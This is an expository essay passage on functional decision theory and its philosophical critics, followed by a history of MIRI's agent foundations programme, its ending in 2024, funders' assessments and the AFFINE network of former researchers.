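In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses the best output for its decision procedure, wherever that procedure is run or predicted. FDT had two forerunners. One was Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, in which agents judge choices from their earlier standpoint. Yudkowsky wrote up the other, timeless decision theory, in 2010. It has agents choose as if they were settling the result of the computation they carry out.

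Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the three rules in the same form:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{EDT:}\quad & \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \text{Obs}=x,\ \text{Act}=a\big)\\
\text{CDT:}\quad & \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \text{do}(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x\big)\\
\text{FDT:}\quad & \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \text{do}(\text{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

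In each case the agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility *V*, given an observation *x*. The rules differ in what the agent imagines when it considers an act. Under EDT, the agent treats the act as evidence and updates all its beliefs.

The "do" in the other two rules comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting one variable directly and recalculating only the variables downstream of it in a graph *G* of dependencies. A CDT agent sets its physical act, so the prediction stays the same. An FDT agent sets the output of its own decision function, and both the act and the prediction are downstream of that output. It therefore compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box, without believing that anything travels back in time. The underlines show that the agent is changing a variable in its model that represents the function's output.

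Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the act and the prediction subjunctive dependence. Two calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. Neither affects the other, but someone who imagines that sum coming out differently has to imagine both displays changing, so the displays subjunctively depend on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, and someone can imagine one in a different colour without imagining any change to the other. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is like the second calculator.

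The link is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins who reason identically in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin gets nothing. Twins who follow CDT both defect, since neither can affect the other's choice. Twins who follow FDT both cooperate, since they recognise that the same reasoning will determine both choices.

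### A lesion, a letter and a lift

Followers of EDT also take one box and cooperate with a twin, so Yudkowsky and Soares needed cases that distinguish EDT from FDT. The traditional one is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

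The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem. A follower of EDT refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, and so gives up $1,000 without improving their health. A follower of CDT smokes. A follower of FDT also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning and would be there whatever the decision function produced.

The smoking lesion problem is weak evidence against EDT. An agent who notices a craving for cigarettes already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. If everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation between smoking and the lesion would disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem "badly confused" and prefer XOR blackmail. MIRI pointed out that the usual repairs to EDT do not apply to XOR blackmail.

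In XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. A follower of EDT who gets the letter pays, since paying would mean that she has no termites, while followers of CDT and FDT refuse. Paying does not affect whether a house has termites, so homeowners who would pay have infestations as often as those who would refuse, and also lose $1,000 whenever they have no termites.

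In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, both older theories appear to fail. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift in return for $1,000 from a cash machine in town. The driver can't enforce the deal, but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in town, a follower of CDT has nothing to gain by paying. A follower of EDT already knows she is safe, so paying would be evidence only of losing $1,000. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert.

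Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000. An agent who will keep her promise gains $989,010 on average, and one who will break it gains $10,000. An agent who follows FDT pays. The FDT formula puts the observation *x* inside the function, so being safe in town determines which output she is choosing. But she does not take her safety for granted when she compares the options, because she imagines that if this procedure refused to pay, she would probably still be in the desert.

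The same reasoning gives a stranger result if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. A follower of FDT who can see the $1 million still takes only that box and leaves the $1,000.

### The argument from getting rich

The case for FDT can be set out in five steps.

1. The better decision theory is the one whose followers end up with more utility in fair problems. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem.
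2. Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker are fair.
3. Followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker case. They do better than followers of EDT in XOR blackmail and the hitchhiker case.
4. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no fair problem in which followers of FDT do systematically worse than followers of a rival theory.
5. So FDT is probably the better theory.

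Causal decision theorists have long replied that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. One could equally invent a predictor who pays people for choosing whichever option comes first alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabetical predictor rewards a method of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor looks only at the choice, and anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

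Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot precisely define what makes a decision problem fair. If someone punishes anybody who acts as a copy of one particular FDT agent would, for example, the punishment depends only on behaviour, yet that agent can never escape it.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz found a deeper difficulty with the definition of fairness. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. Whether a problem counts as fair therefore depends on which kind of dependence matters, which is the point in dispute between causal and functional decision theory.

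Schwarz also questioned how to measure success. Among people who see two full boxes, followers of CDT leave with $1,000 more. FDT does better only if one also counts how rarely followers of CDT see two full boxes. He thought a more relevant question was which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, though he conceded that he couldn't prove this to an opponent.

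Schwarz's own counterexample is a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, but would rather be miserable than not exist. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the son would probably not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and the son follows it and is miserable. A follower of CDT in his position has no children and is happier. A commenter objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. Schwarz replied that the father's choice need only be likely to match the son's.

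William MacAskill, a moral philosopher, made a related criticism in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He distinguished the question of which act is right from that of what sort of person to be. A causal decision theorist can say that it is best to be someone who cooperates, but that defecting is still the right act when the time comes. Abram Demski replied in the comments that this does not rescue CDT, because in many of these problems followers of CDT would, given the chance, choose to run FDT in future, while followers of FDT would keep their own theory.

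That is an advantage for anyone designing an agent, but Schwarz pointed out that an engineer could also get it by building a CDT agent that cares about other people and is too proud to give in to blackmail. This agent would cooperate with its twin and deter blackmailers, though it would still take both of Newcomb's boxes.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor, which errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only because it predicted that she would take Right. It left a note telling her this. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and will never face another predictor.

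Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100, but a follower of FDT takes Left and burns. She reasons that if her procedure chose Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty, saving her $100. MacAskill thinks this violates a minimal requirement on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: someone who knows exactly what the outcome of each act will be should choose the act with the highest utility.

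Demski replied that the choice should be judged by the odds stated in the problem. He compared the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet at a trillion trillion to one. Before the prediction, a person disposed to take Left has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning and otherwise saves $100. That is a good bet unless burning to death is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. This shows that taking Left is the best plan to make in advance, but someone who thinks the earlier odds stop mattering once she can see the bomb can accept that and still refuse to take Left.

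Another commenter noticed that MacAskill had not specified what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it will take Left. In that case, a real person who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and even updateless decision theory tells her to take Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (2026) rules out this reading by stating that the predictor predicted what she would do if she saw the bomb.

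If the simulation does see a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish person would still take Right, because only a real person has a life to lose. The commenter observed that updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". He thought this was a problem for a theory of human choice but not for designing an AI, which need not be selfish in this way.

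### Do two things compute the same function?

FDT also needs a way to tell which parts of the world depend on the agent's decision function. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when a familiar one does not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" abroad, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive" there. MacAskill argued that nothing in the machines determines which interpretation is correct. If so, nothing determines whether a predictor's simulation computes the agent's function, and FDT gives no definite advice.

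Many predictors don't simulate anyone. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor only checks where people come from. On the most natural reading of FDT, the prediction and the choice are merely correlated, so FDT's followers should take both boxes. MacAskill thought this undercut the theory, since one-boxing was supposed to be its main attraction. He added that one could turn a simple physical cause into a full predictor by tiny steps, and that FDT's advice would have to change at one of them.

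Demski was willing to take both boxes against some weak predictors. He also suggested that part of a regularity among Scots might come from how they reason, so that imagining a different decision would mean imagining that some of them chose differently too. Sudden flips occur in any theory that compares expected values, since a tiny change can make the second-best option the best.

He accepted that the calculator problem is a serious challenge, but thought that anyone who explains the mind as computation needs facts about which computations are running. *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* (2020) offers a test, under which a prediction depends on the agent in the relevant sense to the extent that the correlation would survive a change in the agent's source code. The test is clearer for software than for people, who can't choose their source code.

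### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Even with an agreed account of computation, FDT would need the sound logical counterfactuals that the agent in the five-and-ten problem lacks. If a function returns "one box" on some input, it does so necessarily. To consider taking two boxes, the agent must suppose something as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equalling 3,159. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula takes the graph of logical dependencies as given, and they do not know how an agent could learn it.

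Schwarz described several possible problems with supposing that FDT has a different output. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition would imply that the opaque box is both full and empty. If the agent keeps believing basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes, its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. It is also unclear whether the agent may hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. If not, it might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different choice in another.

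MacAskill called FDT a "promissory note" for this reason. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures, many of which must be false, and that people are fairly good at imagining how others would have predicted them. Demski added that CDT also takes its graph as given. Demski's point only partly answers the objection, because Pearl and others have shown how to infer causes from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Logical induction supplies probabilities for unproved statements, but Demski said that so far it had produced only something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities.

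In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Alexander Kocurek (2024) argued that most people can avoid the problem of supposing something mathematically impossible. The phrase "my decision procedure" can pick out whatever procedure a person has, much as "the winner" can pick out different runners. "If my decision procedure had recommended two boxes" then describes a possible world in which the person has a different procedure and the mathematics is unchanged. Only an agent that is certain which function it runs, and holds this fixed while imagining other outputs, has to suppose something impossible. Few people are in that position, but an AI that can read its own source code might be, and the theory was originally developed for such agents.

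For those agents, Kocurek proposed treating the supposition as a reinterpretation of the words that express it, which keeps the probabilities coherent. He left open which reinterpretations are reasonable, so the approach does not yet give a machine a rule to follow.

### Reception among philosophers

Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The journal rejected it, mainly, he said, because it was not clear or accurate enough. He also complained that the paper treated CDT and EDT as discredited, although each has defenders who accept its verdicts in the supposed counterexamples.

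In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, published a paper on FDT by Benjamin Levinstein and Soares, *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The title refers to an old story in which Death will come for a man tomorrow, either in Damascus, where he is, or in Aleppo, where he could flee. Death's appointment book records a perfect prediction of where he will be. The more firmly a follower of CDT expects to be in one city, the better the other looks. A follower of FDT accepts that Death will be in whichever city he chooses, so he stays in Damascus to avoid the journey. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full statement of FDT needs theories of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

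Publication has not ended the dispute. Kocurek, who engages with FDT in detail, is a causal decision theorist. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, presents the disagreement as one between analytic philosophers and the rationalist community around the website LessWrong. A commenter on that essay raised a good objection to the argument that FDT agents end up richer. If an agent may decide in advance to follow FDT, a follower of CDT should also be free to bind herself in advance, and she would then collect many of the same rewards. In defence of FDT, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that one-boxing follows if the agent and the predictor depend on the same function, an assumption that critics such as MacAskill doubt.

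Some recent work is about whether CDT can reach the same verdicts by itself. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers an agent who thinks she might be the copy in the predictor's mind. Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends one-boxing on these grounds when the predictor simulates people's thoughts. Suppose the agent gives herself an even chance of being the simulation and cares about what the real person receives. Taking one box then causes an expected gain of $500,000, because the predictor fills the box if the simulation takes only one, while taking both adds only $500.

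Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction would require such simulation, which is far beyond present technology. A predictor built today would sort people into categories and use each category's past record. He argues that taking both boxes is rational against this kind of predictor. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a predictor with an accurate model of the agent, which this kind lacks.

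## Why MIRI ended the programme in 2024 and what followed

In 2017, MIRI began a different kind of alignment research that relied on writing software. This became its priority, and agent foundations was no longer its main work by the time functional decision theory appeared in a leading philosophy journal. The agent foundations team continued alongside the new research and outlasted it, but left MIRI at the end of June 2024, after the institute's leaders had lost hope that technical research would be ready in time.

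### The research that failed

The new work grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, and hoped to make the resulting systems easier to understand and to aim. They built programs to test their intuitions. Good engineers could contribute to this research, but speeding up agent foundations took an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares still saw the two as approaches to the same problem, and warned that the new work probably wouldn't move anyone who was unmoved by logical inductors.

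In 2018 MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results by default. Soares worried that a theory of how to aim an optimiser might help people build stronger ones. His example of an idea that was safe to share was interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and so makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. His contrasting example was probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the methods that can. Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble.

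Soares's other reason was that researchers had been holding back from ideas whose dangers they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, but to speed up the research overall.

Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020) that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders cannot tell either, because most of the work was never published.

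Soares was writing about the software-based research, not agent foundations. The same update described two pieces of theory, infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as the institute's most interesting public work that year. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true one.

Some of the staff on the failed project left. Over the next two years, MIRI looked for a better plan and published its leaders' increasingly bleak views. It kept the agent foundations team the same size.

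### The leadership's argument

In January 2024, MIRI published its new strategy in an update by Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive (MIRI, 2024). The institute would now try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Bourgon expected policy and public communication to take priority over research. He argued that advanced AI was near, that alignment research was too slow, and that governments had become willing to listen.

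Part of the evidence on timing came from a poll in autumn 2023, in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AI would reach a general, roughly human level. Their median answer was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, and one researcher said 52. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that dangerous AI would need few or no new ideas.

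Bourgon wrote that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little research progress compared with what was needed. Soares and Yudkowsky were even more pessimistic. They thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human minds.

The one source of hope was that governments' attitudes were changing. ChatGPT's release had started a wide public discussion, and Yudkowsky's article calling for a halt was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he knew of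 no plan with better odds.

None of this required MIRI to part with its theorists, and the January update did not suggest that it would. Bourgon promised to continue the alignment research and expand the research team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) still described the institute as supporting various technical research programmes.

In June, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI went on to expand a different team, which studies technical questions in AI governance.

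MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under fiscal sponsorship. The group would have raised its own funds while MIRI provided a legal and financial home, as it did for the forecasting project AI Impacts. MIRI gave no detailed reason for rejecting either option. A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation, since MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

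One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the split but never published it. After talking to the researchers, the supporter decided that they would be better off at their own institution, where they could raise money and choose their direction without depending on leaders who had little hope for their work.

### What a pause would be for

The January update included a dissent in a footnote attributed only to "Lisa", evidently Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research and whom Bourgon thanked for her comments. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought research was the institute's greater strength over a longer period. She doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years, and expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks.

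Thiergart wanted more experimental staff and more technical work on safety standards, rather than keeping agent foundations as it stood. She thought the team's experience could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

A more direct objection came up on the LessWrong forum after the June announcement. The argument was that a halt to AI development is valuable because people can use the extra time, so an organisation campaigning for one has all the more reason to support research that needs time. Even if the plan is for people with enhanced minds to solve alignment later, they would benefit from as much earlier work as possible.

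Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, including projects that would be useful only if a pause happened. He said its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, although he thought the world was better for having it. His reply shifts the argument from whether there is enough time for the research to whether the research is promising. If lack of time were the only problem, MIRI should expect the research to become worthwhile once its campaign succeeded. To reject it even then, one must also think that the approach is unlikely to work, or that nobody alive today is clever enough to make it work.

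A reader of MIRI's January update challenged this pessimism with examples from physics. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but kept the old notions of space and time, and Einstein then produced the theory within a year. The reader also argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. The reader thought it possible that someone would solve it within ten years. The examples show that conceptual progress can be sudden, but they are all successes, so they give little idea of how often a confused field fails to make progress.

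In August 2024, a little over a month after losing his job, Demski wrote about leaving MIRI. The process leading to the decision, and then the search for work and grants, had taken up much of his research time that year. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue much the same research, and he intended to.

His main complaint was about secrecy. He accepted that some work should be private, but said his years at MIRI had left him burned out on secrecy. There had always been an idea that something would happen if the researchers made a good enough discovery, but he never knew what. He also thought secrecy had slowed the research significantly by cutting it off from feedback, whereas Soares had predicted the opposite in 2018. Both men were judging from their experience at MIRI, without a comparison group.

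### What funders made of the research

The most thorough outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that later aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. In 2016 it examined five recent results that MIRI considered among its best, all on agent foundations. It sent each of the four written papers to two technical advisers and one or two outside academics. The advisers came from a group that included Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

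The reviewers mostly found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. On one summary of the advisers' view, the five results amounted to one to three years' work by a bright, unsupervised graduate student. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000, after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. It made the grant partly because MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem, and partly because it was unsure of its own judgement.

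MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that prediction was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about progress, but MIRI also had no quick way to show outsiders that its work was good. Logical induction, the programme's strongest result, was one of the five, but only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, because it was not yet written up and MIRI had asked for confidentiality.

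A year later, a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy regarded as outstanding gave logical induction a very positive review. This was the main reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). Most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and it had become more confident only that the research had a real, if small, chance of being extremely valuable. Further grants of about $2.7 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020 supported the whole institute while its main research was the unpublished software work, so they are poor evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of agent foundations.

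### Does the theory apply to neural networks?

In 2017 Dewey explained his own doubts. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory accounts of how an AI should reason, and he considered MIRI's decision theory a significant advance in philosophy. But he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to find or fix a fault in a real AI system. One might be able to describe a neural network as roughly approximating an ideal predictor without learning anything about how the network could fail.

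Dewey thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other research. He had more hope for training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

Soares's general answer to this kind of criticism was that nobody was supposed to use logical induction in machine learning. He thought it mattered because researchers could now write down a sensible way, in principle, to assign probabilities to mathematical facts, which they could not do a few years earlier. However, he conceded in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to general AI, most of the value of MIRI's research would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. By 2023 MIRI's leaders thought it quite possible that deep learning was that close.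 By Soares's own reasoning, this weakened the case for the programme, even if the theory was as good as he believed.

Clara Collier argued in *Asterisk* magazine in 2025 that MIRI had not changed its core story about AI risk, even though modern systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. If she is right about what they learn, researchers have less need of a theory of agency to work out how to give a machine suitable goals. A MIRI employee replied that the institute's argument had never depended on how the AI was built, and that systems grown through training are even harder to align than systems designed by hand. This reply is a defence of MIRI's fears about AI, but it doesn't show that agent foundations would make a neural network any safer.

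### Faster proofs and missing definitions

AI systems have since become able to prove major theorems. If they can quickly do much of the mathematics that once took a team years, a short deadline is a weaker objection to a mathematical programme. The supporter who drafted the open letter had similarly argued in 2024 that agent foundations should be ready to take advantage of a period in which AI could do much of the research. But the same progress is also evidence that less time remains before AI becomes dangerous.

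Much of the difficulty in agent foundations comes before there is a theorem to prove. In *AFFINE event prep*, a mid-2026 funding request on Manifund, the organisers of an alignment seminar argue that the well-defined problems now available will not fill the "gaping holes" in researchers' understanding, and that the field's incentives strongly discourage the open-ended work that might. AFFINE's account of its first seminar lists mind, life and values among the concepts that are still inadequate. The organisers had an interest in making this argument because they were raising money for such work, but the history of MIRI's programme gives it some support.

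Nobody can prove that an agent handles logical counterfactuals correctly until someone defines correct handling. The tiling theorem for updateless agents likewise still needs a better assumption, and logical induction depended on first choosing the right criterion.

Fast proofs could still help with definitions, because researchers could quickly discover that a proposed definition has an absurd consequence and try another. Soares thought in 2018 that some confusions could be cleared up only after others had been. If so, AI could shorten each step, but researchers could still have a long series of steps to work through.

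### The researchers after MIRI

Garrabrant, Demski and their colleagues left to work as independent researchers. Demski asked for donations on the crowdfunding site Patreon and applied for grants. His 2025 paper on trust and tiling, written with two co-authors, continued what he regards as his main research programme. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the logical induction paper, had also left MIRI. In 2024 he mentored Mateusz Bagiński, a fellow at the AI safety research programme PIBBSS, according to Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*. Bagiński later created the AFFINE seminar.

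AFFINE, short for Agent Foundations Field Network, began as an attempt to bring several former MIRI researchers into one organisation. They hadn't settled on a leader or a common agenda, and the network raised relatively little money, so individuals were still applying for grants separately. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, give AFFINE $165,000 for technical research, less than MIRI was spending every two weeks.

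The network has since turned to training. Thirty fellows attended its first seminar, which ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 in Hostačov, a village near Prague. AFFINE listed Demski among the mentors, along with Cole Wyeth, who had studied embedded versions of AIXI, and Paul Rapoport, one of Demski's co-authors on the tiling paper. The operation is small, and its three organisers asked on Manifund for two months' pay at the minimum wage to prepare the next event. They hope eventually to build a permanent hub and support several research organisations. Bagiński has since opened applications for a second seminar, in southern Portugal in January 2027.

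### MIRI since the split

MIRI's best-known work since the split is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares that became a *New York Times* bestseller. It argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. The governance team has drafted an international agreement to halt such development and studies how governments could monitor the chips involved. In late 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

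That winter MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and to have $10 million left before any new donations. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of its governance work. MIRI said it still did a small amount of technical alignment work in-house.
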